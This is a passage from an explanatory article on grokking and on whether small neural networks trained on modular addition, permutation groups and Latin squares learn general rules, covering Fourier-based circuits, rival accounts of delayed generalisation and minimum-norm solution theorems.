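# Whether small neural networks can learn abstract mathematical concepts and generalise beyond their training task

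## What "small", "concept" and "generalise" mean here

Since about 2022, machine learning researchers have commonly studied small neural networks trained on a single mathematical task, such as addition on a clock face. They train a network on part of an operation's table of answers and test it on the rest, which it often fills in perfectly. Researchers disagree about what the network has then learned. It may have learned a rule that works only for that table, or something closer to what a mathematician means by addition, or by an operation in which order does not matter. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers use the words "small", "concept" and "generalise" differently.

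### Networks and training

A neural network is a function built from simple steps. Numbers go in, pass through several layers and come out as scores for the possible answers. Each layer multiplies its input by a grid of numbers W, adds a list of numbers b, and bends the result with a fixed function σ:

output = σ(W · input + b)

A common choice for σ replaces every negative value with zero. The entries of all the grids and lists are the network's parameters. Training changes only these parameters, so anything the network learns about its subject must be stored in them. A plain stack of such layers is a multilayer perceptron. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, reads a sequence of symbols and also has "attention" layers that carry information between positions in the sequence.

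A network represents each input symbol as a list of numbers, called its embedding. With five symbols and two numbers for each, the embeddings have ten parameters and can be drawn as five points on paper. The points start in random places and training moves them. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for most later experiments by using 128 numbers per symbol and making each symbol an arbitrary token. Such a network gets no information from decimal notation, so it can learn about "3" only from the equations in which "3" occurs.

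During training a program compares the network's answers with the right ones, computes a measure of error (the loss), and nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers it, thousands of times over. Most of these experiments add weight decay, a penalty that keeps shrinking the parameters. In its simplest form one training step is

new θ = θ − η · (slope of the loss at θ) − η · λ · θ

where θ stands for the parameters, η for the step size and λ for the strength of the decay. The last term pulls each parameter towards zero unless the examples keep pushing it back, which makes a solution with many large parameters expensive to maintain. When Power and colleagues trained networks to compose permutations of five objects, weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed, compared with most of the other adjustments they tried.

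Held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers a network gives on examples that researchers set aside before training. Accuracy on the training examples cannot replace it, because networks are good at memorising. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which networks with millions of parameters fitted randomly assigned labels without error, although random labels contain no rule to find.

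### A table with holes

Modular addition is addition that wraps round at a fixed number p, the modulus. Hours on a clock wrap round at 12. With p = 5 the whole operation fits into 25 cells, and here five of them are hidden:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | ? | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | ? |
| **3** | ? | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | ? | 1 | 2 | 3 |

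From the top row down, the missing answers are 2, 4, 1, 3 and 0. Coverage is the fraction of all possible inputs that occur in training, so a network that trains on the other 20 cells has a coverage of 80%. Real experiments use larger tables and usually hide a larger share of the cells. *Beyond Quadratic Loss* (2026) uses a modulus of 53 and trains on half of the 2,809 sums. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) uses a modulus of 113, which gives 12,769 sums, and a coverage of 30%. Because the table is finite, researchers can check every hidden cell, so held-out accuracy is exact.

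The five numbers and their addition form a group, which is a set with an operation that meets three conditions. The operation is associative, so (1 + 3) + 4 and 1 + (3 + 4) both give 3. The set has an identity element, here 0, which leaves every element unchanged when added to it. Every element also has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity, as 3 does with 2. This group is abelian, meaning the order of the two inputs never matters, so the completed table is symmetric across the diagonal. The ways of shuffling three or more cards also form a group, but it isn't abelian, because doing two shuffles in the opposite order can leave the cards arranged differently.

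The names of the elements don't matter, so relabelling the five numbers as five Greek letters gives the same group. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* that relabelling doesn't change the learning problem either for networks that give each symbol its own embedding, because swapping the embeddings around undoes the renaming.

Power and colleagues compare the network's task to solving a Sudoku, and the holes in the table above can likewise be filled without knowing how to add. A reader who has never heard of addition can fill all five by elimination, because every row contains each number once. A reader who has noticed only the mirror symmetry can fill them by copying 4 + 2 into 2 + 4 and so on. Both score 100%, as does someone who adds, so held-out accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the coverage. These shortcuts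 are much less useful when coverage is lower. With 113 symbols and 30% of the cells visible, elimination still leaves about 56 candidates for a typical hidden cell, and only three in ten hidden cells have a visible mirror image. With 100 symbols and 80% visible, as for some of the networks in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026), elimination leaves about five.

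### How small is small

The networks in this literature range from fewer than a hundred parameters to tens of millions. The smallest are in *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center's collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, for tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. Networks for modular arithmetic tend to have a few hundred thousand parameters, such as the 211,456 in *Beyond Quadratic Loss* and the about 400,000, excluding embeddings, in the experiments of Power and colleagues. The standard model in *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), which does ordinary multi-digit arithmetic, has 10.63 million. The transformers of Kvinge and colleagues, with four blocks and a width of 1,000, have nearly 50 million if their layers have the usual proportions.

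A transformer can add two ten-digit numbers with very few parameters. Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs a public contest for the smallest one that does so with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 held-out sums. The first entries had 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026), a self-published report, describes one with 57 that got all 10,010 test sums right. The contest lists networks with parameters set by hand separately, and these go down to ten parameters. An AI research agent described in *Infinity Machine* (2026) designed one with five. A hand-set network proves that the architecture can represent addition, but it is no evidence that training would find such parameters, so it has little bearing on what networks learn.

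Researchers choose small networks mostly because they take little compute to train. The run with modulus 113 took 3.7 minutes on one graphics processor. Researchers can repeat runs this short until chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the result. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) covers 13 moduli, 10 levels of coverage and 50 random starts for each combination, or 6,500 runs for a single operation. Repetition matters because Kvinge and colleagues found that networks trained with identical settings could differ a good deal in internal structure.

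Small networks are also attractive because one can inspect every parameter, though this does not mean they are well understood. ARC's researchers believe they can more or less fully explain a network with 32 parameters, but despite substantial effort they did not fully explain one with 432.

For some tasks, small size does not seem to prevent a network from learning abstract concepts. In *Learning the greatest common divisor* (2023), accuracy hardly changed between 300,000 and 700 million parameters. In *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks* (2021), the best model overall on tests with newly combined problems had about half a million parameters and beat much larger ones. Other concepts may still need a bigger network.

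### Four kinds of generalisation

To generalise is to answer correctly where training supplied no answer, and the little table allows for four versions of that.

Generalising, in the everyday sense, means filling in missing cells. A network trained on the 20 visible cells is tested on 2 + 4. Its training data included 2 as a first input and 4 as a second input, but never together.

If we now remove every sum that has 4 as an input, nine cells in all, and train on the remaining sixteen, 4 becomes an unseen symbol, though it can still appear as an answer, as in 1 + 3. A person who has noticed that adding 0 changes nothing can answer 4 + 0 at once, without knowing what 4 means. The question is much harder for a network of the usual kind, because no training example has changed the embedding of 4 from its random starting values. Kvinge and colleagues ran this test, and none of their networks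 passed it reliably, though the same kinds of network could fill in missing cells almost without error.

Longer or newly combined problems use familiar symbols in an unfamiliar arrangement. To solve 2 + 4 + 3, a network trained on pairs must get 1 from the first addition and use it in a second. If training contained sums and differences but never both in one problem, 2 + 4 − 3 is a new combination. Researchers call handling unseen symbols or longer problems out-of-distribution generalisation, because training never sampled such inputs. High accuracy at one length is weak evidence of accuracy at another. Zarechnev's 57-parameter network has a perfect score on numbers of up to ten digits, but the test includes no longer numbers.

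The last version is a different task, such as multiplication on the same five symbols, where 2 × 4 = 3. Nobody expects right answers here without further training, so researchers measure transfer, which is whether the network learns multiplication faster or better for having learned addition. Tasks that look different can be the same, however. Multiplying 1, 2, 3 and 4 modulo 5 is the same as adding modulo 4 under other names, because the four numbers can be written as powers of 2 and multiplying them adds the exponents. Power and colleagues point out that the same holds for every prime modulus, and that a network which receives arbitrary tokens cannot tell the two operations apart.

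A network can succeed at any one of these and fail at the next, because each requires something the previous one did not. To fill in missing cells, the network needs a rule over embeddings that training has already shaped. An unseen symbol has no trained embedding. A longer problem requires an intermediate result that the network can reuse, and a new task requires part of the old solution to remain useful when the answers change.

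### Three tests for having a concept

One can test for the concept that order does not matter in a network's behaviour by asking for 2 + 4 and 4 + 2 and checking that the answers agree. Kvinge and colleagues call the share of agreeing pairs symmetric consistency, and they count matching answers even when they are wrong.

Researchers can also look for a concept in the activations, the numbers that the middle layers produce for a given input. If the network treats 2 + 4 and 4 + 2 as one problem, their activations should lie closer together than those of 2 + 4 and 3 + 3, which are different problems with the same answer. Researchers also use linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the activations to find out what can be read from them.

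The remaining test is causal, and checks whether altering the structure changes the answer. Suppose a researcher has found the pattern a network uses to represent its first input. Overwriting the pattern for 2 with the pattern for 3 should then change the answer to 2 + 4 from 1 to 2. If the answer stays at 1, the pattern was present but the network was not computing with it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several sciences speak of representation, makes the same distinction. An internal state can carry relevant information in an easily readable form and still have no effect on what the system does. The effect must also depend on that information. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto used to mop up spilled milk. The map has an effect, but its information about streets plays no part in it. The edit therefore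 has to change the answer in the way the concept predicts. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022), the models met several criteria for having concepts but failed those concerned with causality.

A lookup table shows why behaviour is not enough. A table that stores all 25 sums gives perfect answers and has a symmetric consistency of 1, as Kvinge and colleagues warn. It passes the behavioural test for every concept that is true of addition, but its entries are unconnected. If the entry for 2 + 4 were changed to 0, the entry for 4 + 2 would still be 1.

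A linear probe could easily mislead here, because if each cell has its own switch, a probe trained on all 25 cells can reproduce any labelling of them, even a random one. This is why Kvinge and colleagues, when they probe for a meaningful subset of a group, also probe for a random subset of the same size. In the lookup table both probes succeed equally well, so they show no sign of structure, and there is nothing for the causal test to examine.

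Sceptics about machine understanding call a system of this sort a "blockhead", after the philosopher Ned Block. Held-out accuracy rules out the simplest blockhead, a list of the training cells, because that list has no entry for 2 + 4. But a new list copied from a trained network's 25 answers would agree with the network on every possible question. The list and the network differ in where the five held-out answers came from and in how they produce them internally. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a similar difference between two trained networks, which output an identical picture but represent it internally in very different ways.

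## How a small network comes to compute modular addition

A network trained on part of an addition table can fit its training examples long before it can predict the missing entries. Power and colleagues reported this delay at a workshop in 2021 and named it grokking. Accuracy on the missing entries stays near chance during the delay, then rises, often abruptly, and can reach 100%. Researchers could therefore compare copies of one network from before and after the rise, both perfect on the training examples, and study what had changed inside it.

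### The original experiments

Most of the tables that Power and colleagues used had a modulus of 97. They covered addition, subtraction, division and several polynomials such as x² + xy + y². Another table covered the group S5, the 120 permutations of five objects. In each run, the researchers trained a two-layer transformer on a random fraction of one table.

In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the division table. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but held-out accuracy barely moved until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up. Held-out error grew between step 100 and step 100,000, so the usual practice of stopping when it no longer improves would have ended training before the network generalised. They switched weight decay off for this run to show how late generalisation can begin. Long delays were typical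 only when the training set was barely large enough. With more examples, training and held-out accuracy rose more or less together.

The network failed to generalise on some tables. On x³ + xy² + y, it only memorised the examples it had seen, even with 95% of the cells visible and 100,000 steps of training. Yet it did learn an operation that divides x by y when y is odd and subtracts y from x when y is even, so an operation doesn't have to follow a single rule to be learnable. Operations in which the order of the inputs doesn't matter tended to need fewer examples than similar ones in which it does. Power and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the transformer can easily ignore the order of its inputs.

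The researchers also plotted the network's last layer in two dimensions. For modular addition, the numbers lay on a ring, and lines joining each number to the one 8 higher followed the ring around.

### Adding numbers by adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what the ring was for. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums modulo 113 and then analysed its parameters.

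The network's embedding places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the point with coordinates

cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa), where wₖ = 2πk/p

These coordinates are Fourier features. The frequency is the number of times the sequence 0, 1, 2, … winds round the circle before it returns to its start. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, and the middle layers do this with the identities taught in school trigonometry:

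cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb)

sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa)cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa)sin(wₖb)

The last layer gives each candidate answer c the score cos(wₖ(a + b − c)). This score reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens when c is the right answer.

Take 3 + 5 modulo 7 with frequency 1. Each step round the circle is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 3 lies at 154.3 degrees, with coordinates (−0.90, 0.43), and 5 lies at 257.1 degrees, with coordinates (−0.22, −0.97). The identities combine the two points into (0.62, 0.78), which is the point at 51.4 degrees and belongs to the number 1. The answer 1 therefore scores exactly 1, and its neighbours 0 and 2 score about 0.62. Frequency 2 gives different scores to the wrong answers:

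| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but the right answer scores only 0.38 more than its nearest rival. With two frequencies the lead grows to 1.6, because both give the right answer their highest score but score the wrong answers differently. Using more than one frequency matters more when the modulus is larger. Modulo 113, frequency 14 gives an answer that is wrong by 8 a score of 0.998, barely below the right answer's score of 1, but frequency 35 gives the same wrong answer −0.990. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies, and other runs used different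 ones.

The identities require multiplying one input's sine by another's cosine, which a layer that only weights and adds its inputs can't do. Attention makes this possible by multiplying the values it passes on by weights that depend on the inputs. Two of the network's four attention heads did roughly this. Of the 512 neurons in the next layer, 433 closely followed a single frequency.

The sines and cosines could still be a by-product, so Nanda and colleagues deleted parts of the pattern. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the error sharply, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. When they deleted the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the five sines and five cosines, the network did worse than random guessing. The circle therefore passes much of the causal test, since the network depends on it and on little else, although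 deleting a pattern is a less precise test than swapping it for another.

### Three phases of training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final frequencies, they looked for them in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They measured how well each copy did using only those frequencies, and how well it did on the training examples with those frequencies removed. The second measurement shows how much of the network's success on those examples still comes from memorising them.

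In the first 1,400 epochs, or passes through the training set, the network memorised the training examples. Its training error fell, but it did not yet use the frequencies it would finally rely on. The circuit formed between epoch 1,400 and about epoch 9,400. Held-out error stayed flat during this phase, but removing those frequencies increasingly hurt performance on the training examples, because the network was switching from memory to the circle to solve them. In the cleanup phase, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the parameters shrank quickly, the remaining memorisation disappeared and held-out accuracy rose sharply.

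So the jump marks the end of a long, gradual change. Much of the circuit was already in place, but leftover memorisation masked its effect. These measurements can only be made in hindsight, because they require removing everything except the final frequencies, which aren't known in advance.

Weight decay may explain why the network abandons a solution that already fits every training example. Memorising more examples requires larger parameters overall, while the circle requires the same parameter size for 100 examples as for 10,000. Once both solutions fit the examples, there is little error left to reduce, and the constant shrinking of the parameters favours the solution that works with smaller ones. Nanda and colleagues offer this as an intuition, and several of their runs fit it. Without weight decay or a substitute for it, their networks didn't grok. With a modulus of 53, the networks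 never generalised under the usual decay, but they did when it was five times as strong. The researchers guess that so small a table can be memorised without large parameters. With a modulus of 401, where 30% of the table is about 48,000 sums, networks generalised at once.

The million-step division run is harder to explain this way, because it had no weight decay. Nanda and colleagues speculate that "slingshots", sudden instabilities that some training methods produce when the error is tiny, can incidentally have the same effect as weight decay. Many of their one-layer networks grokked without slingshots, so slingshots can't be the general cause either.

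### Rival explanations of the delay

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attribute grokking to the overall size of the network's parameters. As that size increases, training error typically falls and stays low, while held-out error falls and then rises again, so only parameters of intermediate size fit the training examples and also generalise. A network whose parameters start too large therefore fits its training examples quickly, but may take a long time to shrink them into that intermediate range. Liu and colleagues used this explanation to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from algorithmic tables, which is stronger evidence than fitting an explanation to a single training curve afterwards.

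*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) is closer to Nanda and colleagues' account. It treats the network as a memorising circuit plus a generalising circuit, and explains that the network switches from the first to the second because the generalising circuit can produce equally confident answers with smaller parameters. For modular addition, the paper hypothesises that no other kind of circuit has much effect on the error.

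Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence* that the network generalises because its whole structure becomes simpler. They trained a 48-layer transformer, far larger than usual, on arithmetic modulo 97, and estimated how compressible its parameters were after rounding each to one of four levels. Compressibility rose sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, as the network began to generalise. By the end of training, they could bypass the attention heads in layers 16 to 31 with almost no loss of accuracy. This describes the change well, but a network that had switched to a compact algorithm for some other reason would presumably look simpler too.

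Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, challenge most of these accounts by producing grokking without a neural network. They used a kernel machine, which answers a new question by comparing it with every training example and weighting their answers by similarity. The procedure repeats three steps:

1. Fit the training examples exactly.
2. Measure which directions in the input most affect the output.
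3. Stretch the inputs along those directions and start again.

With a modulus of 61, training error was zero in every round. For about eight rounds, held-out accuracy stayed near zero and held-out error hardly changed. Accuracy then rose quickly to 100%. The grid of numbers that stores the stretching had been changing steadily from the start. It developed diagonal stripes as the entry for each pair of numbers came to depend only on their difference modulo 61.

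The kernel machine has no layers whose parameters could shrink, and no part of it memorises first and generalises later. So Mallinar and colleagues conclude that neither parameter size nor circuit efficiency can explain grokking in general. The same applies to the proposal that a network begins in a "lazy" regime, where it learns no features, and later enters a "rich" one, because in their experiments the features improved from the beginning.

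Weight decay may still matter in neural networks despite Mallinar and colleagues' result, since they also report that networks which failed to generalise without a penalty did so once they had one. Both kinds of learner are slow to discover the right features, and a further experiment supports this. When Mallinar and colleagues scrambled the inputs with a random striped grid before training, neural networks trained on 17.5% of the table reached 100% accuracy within several hundred epochs. Without the grid, they had not reached it after 3,000. Most of the delay therefore disappears when the features are supplied in advance. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) builds on a similar expectation, that a network whose design leaves less room for memorising should skip the long memorising phase.

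### Other algorithms for the same table

The method Nanda and colleagues found later became known as the "clock". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the "pizza", a method Zhong and colleagues had found when they changed the training settings. A pizza network also puts its inputs on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. For 3 and 5, which add up to 1 modulo 7, the midpoint is (−0.56, −0.27). For 0 and 1, which have the same sum, it is (0.81, 0.39), on the opposite side of the centre. Both points lie on one straight line through the centre, as do the midpoints of all other pairs that add up to 1. Each possible answer has its own line, like the cuts across a pizza, and the network has to identify which line the midpoint is on.

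Averaging is easier than multiplying, but the signal is weak when the two inputs lie almost opposite each other, because their midpoint falls close to the centre, where all the lines meet. The clock doesn't have this problem. Zhong and colleagues found both circuits in a single network, so one can't infer which algorithm a network uses from its task and a perfect score.

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and pizza algorithms are versions of a more general method, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. If a modulus splits into factors that share no divisor other than 1, one can add modulo each factor separately and combine the results. Modulo 15, for example, 8 + 11 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5, and the only number below 15 that fits both is 4. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and the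 answer is the one number that all the cosets share.

A prime modulus such as 7 has no factors for the network to use. McCracken and colleagues propose that the network uses approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. In the score table for 3 + 5, for example, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 0, 1 and 2, and frequency 2 gives them to 1, 4 and 5. Only 1, the correct answer, is in both sets. The researchers found this pattern in clocks, pizzas and multilayer perceptrons, in networks of one to four layers, and for both prime and composite moduli.

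McCracken and colleagues unify the clock and pizza accounts by describing the networks in less detail. The two kinds of network still compute different intermediate results, and anyone editing one would need to know which kind it was. Their theorem also assumes that each neuron follows a single wave. They checked this assumption on trained networks but did not prove that training must produce such neurons.

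How orderly an algorithm looks also depends on the researcher's choice of coordinates. Multiplying modulo a prime p amounts to adding exponents, as with the powers of 2 modulo 5. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks trained to multiply modulo p add these exponents on a clock, using a few frequencies that become visible when one arranges the numbers by exponent. Earlier researchers thought the networks used a different and messier method, because they seemed to use nearly every frequency. According to the paper, they seemed to do so because multiplication had been analysed with the Fourier transform that suits addition.

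Periodic features also appear when the inputs are images. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise, to do modular addition with images instead of symbols. The model also grokked, and it combined the images' periodic features using the same trigonometric identities.

### The dispute over permutations

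Angles suit addition because adding is like turning a wheel. Permutations are harder because S5, unlike the turns of a wheel, isn't abelian. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm that covers both. It relies on what mathematicians call a representation of a group, which has nothing to do with a network's internal representations. A group representation assigns to every element g an invertible square grid of numbers ρ(g), in such a way that multiplying grids matches combining elements:

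ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

For modular addition, the matrices can be rotations of the plane, and multiplying two rotations adds their angles. Each frequency gives a different representation, so the clock algorithm is a special case of this matrix method.

In the general algorithm, the embeddings supply ρ(a) and ρ(b), and the middle layer multiplies them to get ρ(ab). The last layer scores each candidate c by the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹), which is the sum of the numbers on the grid's diagonal. The trace is largest when c is the right answer, because abc⁻¹ is then the identity. For rotations, the trace is twice the cosine of the rotation angle.

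For S5, Chughtai and colleagues found that their main network relied on two representations. The "standard" representation scores a candidate by the number of objects that it and the right answer send to the same place, minus one. The other gives 1 or −1 according to whether the candidate and the right answer differ by an even or odd number of swaps. The closest wrong candidates agree with the right answer on three of the five objects and differ from it by exactly one swap, so the second representation lowers their scores. Together the two explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores, and deleting the rest left the error unchanged. Networks trained from other starting points used the same kind of algorithm with other representations.

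Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, analysed similar one-hidden-layer networks for S5 and for S6, the permutations of six objects, and came to a different conclusion. In their account, the networks use subgroups, smaller groups inside the large one. For example, the 24 permutations that leave the first object in place form a subgroup of S5. Multiplying all of them by a fixed permutation gives a coset of the subgroup. There are five such cosets, each containing the 24 permutations that send the first object to a particular position. A network that can identify which coset the product falls into, for enough subgroups, can find the product by elimination. The clusters in Power and colleagues' earlier plot for S5 were also cosets, which was an early hint of this method.

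The dispute is hard to settle partly because both accounts can predict the same scores. Suppose a coset network gives a candidate answer one point for each object that it sends to the same place as the right answer does. The candidate's total equals its score from the standard representation plus one. Good predictions of the scores, such as the 84.8%, therefore can't decide between the two accounts. Deciding between them requires evidence about individual neurons and about what happens when researchers alter them.

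Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried to combine the representation and coset accounts in what they call a "ρ-set circuit". If the matrices of a representation only permute a finite set of vectors, the group elements that leave one of the vectors in place form a subgroup, and those that send it to any other given vector form a coset. The same vectors can therefore fit both accounts. They backed their explanation with compact proofs, which guarantee a level of accuracy with less computation than trying every input. Such proofs are a demanding test because a vague or mistaken explanation yields a weak guarantee or none.

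### Whether grokking is understanding

A delayed jump in held-out accuracy is poor evidence that a network has just come to understand its task, even though the effect is named after "grok", Robert Heinlein's word for understanding something thoroughly. When Nanda and colleagues trained on 60% or more of the table, their networks generalised without any delay and still used the Fourier algorithm. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found delayed generalisation in linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to data and involves nothing most people would call understanding. They also induced the delay on algorithmic tables by adding input dimensions that carried irrelevant information.

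The algorithm is better evidence of understanding, because the network answers a hidden sum by the same steps as a visible one. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) trains a network on 40% of the S5 table and argues that it can fill in the other 8,640 cells only by learning the rule of composition. Elimination alone would leave about 44 candidates for a typical hidden cell. But the rule the network learns may be a calculation with matrices or a search through cosets, and perhaps neither is what a mathematician has in mind when composing two permutations.

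Mallinar and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with the whole table as training data, a kernel machine with suitable striped features carries out exactly the Fourier algorithm. Anyone who credits the network with understanding addition because of its algorithm therefore has to credit the kernel machine too, although it works by comparing inputs with stored examples. One can accept that, but then understanding in this sense is fairly common among learning methods and not special to neural networks.

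The algorithm works only for the p symbols in the addition table. The trigonometric identities it uses hold for every angle, but the network has stored angles only for those symbols. Chughtai and colleagues describe the embeddings of their S5 network as memorised lookup tables, with calculation starting only after the lookup.

Correct answers on the whole table also don't determine what a network computes for other inputs. Mallinar and colleagues point out that the inputs are lists of zeros and ones, which could also contain fractions, and that infinitely many functions agree on the whole table but differ in between. Suppose an ideal clock for modulus 7 receives an even mixture of "3" and "4" as one input and "5" as the other. The mixture lands at the angle for 3.5 and the sum lands at the angle for 1.5, so the answers 1 and 2 tie. Another network could answer 6 for the same input and still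 get all 49 sums in the table right.

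## Which rules can be recovered from part of a table

The visible cells of a table don't logically determine the hidden ones, because any way of filling in the hidden cells is consistent with the visible ones. A network that fills them in correctly must therefore be biased towards some completions over others, and that bias must suit the table. Weight decay is one source of such a bias, since it favours solutions with small parameters. Gu and colleagues ask which tables a network can complete because of this bias.

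### Latin squares and relabelling

Their tables are Latin squares, in which each of q symbols occurs exactly once in every row and every column. A finished Sudoku is a Latin square with an extra condition on its blocks. Every group table is a Latin square, because in a group the equation a + x = c has exactly one solution. But most large Latin squares aren't group tables, and a typical one can't be described much more briefly than by listing its entries.

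The rows, columns and answers can each have their own relabelling, instead of the five numbers being renamed the same way throughout. For example, if we swap the rows for 0 and 1 in the addition table modulo 5 but leave the columns alone, row 0, column 1 holds 2 and row 1, column 0 holds 0. The order of the inputs now matters, and 0 no longer leaves every number unchanged. Yet the learning problem is the same for a network with separate embeddings for its first and second inputs. Such a network's success on the addition table therefore can't show that it has the concept that order doesn't matter, because it would do equally well on the swapped table, where order does matter.

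Relabelling also makes a simple formula look complicated. When the number of symbols is prime, every table can be written as a polynomial. Addition is just x + y, but random relabellings of addition with 97 symbols need more than 9,100 of the 9,409 possible terms. Random Latin squares need about as many, so anyone judging by the number of terms would expect the two kinds of table to be equally hard to recover.

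Gu and colleagues tested this with small networks that had one hidden layer of 512 units, training each on 30% of the cells for 80,000 steps. They did three training runs on each of ten relabellings of addition. All 30 runs memorised their training cells and then generalised, with a median held-out accuracy of 1.000 and a minimum of 0.969. As a control, they did three runs on each of eight randomly built Latin squares. All 24 runs fitted their training cells, but their held-out accuracy ended under 0.0014, below the chance level of about 0.01. A network can do worse than chance here by favouring symbols that appeared in its training cells for the same row or column. These are always wrong, because a Latin square never repeats a symbol in a row or column.

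### The smallest networks that fit

A successful run shows that one solution generalises, but another run might end at a different solution that doesn't. Gu and colleagues therefore study all the smallest solutions at once. They call this the minimum-norm solution set, and it contains every choice of parameters θ that solves the following problem:

minimise ‖θ‖², the sum of the squared parameters, subject to

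score of the right answer ≥ 1 + score of any other answer, on every visible cell

Without the required lead of 1, one could keep shrinking the parameters without changing any answer, so there would be no smallest solution. The solutions in the set all fit the visible cells but may disagree about the hidden ones. Depending on which cells are visible, all, some or none of these solutions may generalise.

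For abelian groups, Gu and colleagues proved that at any fixed coverage above zero, even 5%, the accuracy of the worst solution in the set approaches 100% as the group tables grow. This holds with a probability that approaches 1 over the random choice of visible cells.

The proof first shows that a small network can compute the whole table. The network uses a version of the Fourier algorithm with about log q frequencies, and it scores the right answer between 1 and 9 points above every wrong one. Its size, measured by the sizes of its layers, grows no faster than q√(log q). This network fits any choice of visible cells, so the smallest solutions can't be larger than it is.

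Now suppose that one of the smallest solutions, F, is wrong on a fixed share of the hidden cells. Call the Fourier network F* and form the combination

D = 9F − F*

On a visible cell, the right answer leads by at least 1 in F and so by at least 9 in 9F. Subtracting F* reduces that lead by at most 9, so D never puts a wrong answer ahead there. On a hidden cell that F gets wrong, some wrong answer ties or leads, and subtracting F* moves it at least one point further ahead. D would therefore be a simple network that fits every visible cell but favours wrong answers by at least one point on a large part of the table.

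Gu and colleagues prove that a low-complexity network that fits the visible cells is almost never confidently wrong on the others. Such networks can be confidently wrong in only a limited number of patterns, which can be listed before the visible cells are drawn. Each pattern covers so many cells that a random draw almost certainly includes one of them and exposes the error. The chance that the draw misses a given pattern shrinks like e^(−cq²), for some constant c > 0, and the number of patterns grows too slowly to offset this.

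For a random Latin square the result is the reverse, and the proof only involves counting. A learner that sees n cells can receive at most qⁿ different sets of answers, so it can produce at most qⁿ different completed tables. There are at least (q/e²)^(q²) Latin squares, far too many for most of them to lie near one of those completions. For coverage α, the probability that a learner reaches held-out accuracy τ is at most

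(2e²)^(q²) · q^(−τ(1−α)q²)

With 97 symbols and 30% coverage, this bound puts the chance of reaching 90% accuracy below 10⁻⁷⁷⁰. The bound is weaker for lower accuracies, ruling out 80% only with about 123 or more symbols and 50% only with about 2,200 or more.

This limit holds for people and for networks of any size, so failing on a random Latin square does not show that a small network is a poor learner. The 24 control runs performed far below the limit. The theorem doesn't strictly cover them, though, because the procedure that built their tables may not pick every Latin square equally often.

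### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem for abelian groups describes idealised solutions, those with minimum norm. Nobody has verified that the 30 successful networks are among them, and training for a fixed number of steps may not reach one. The theory also assumes q² hidden units, or 9,409 for 97 symbols, and the proof doesn't extend to networks with more than one hidden layer.

The theorem also doesn't explain why 30% was enough. The proof suggests that the coverage should be much larger than (log q)³/√q, which Gu and colleagues record as a question for further work. With natural logarithms, this expression is about 9.7 for 97 symbols, although coverage can't exceed 1. Taken literally, it drops below 1 only beyond about 24 million symbols.

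Measurements are broadly consistent with the theorem. Gu and colleagues looked for the lowest coverage at which all five of their training runs on modular addition reached perfect accuracy. It was 33% with 47 symbols, 25% with 79, 23% with 113 and 20% with 211. The number of cells needed still rose, from 728 to 8,904, because the tables grew faster than the coverage fell.

Gu and colleagues also compared several tables with 64 symbols at about 30% coverage, training six networks on each kind:

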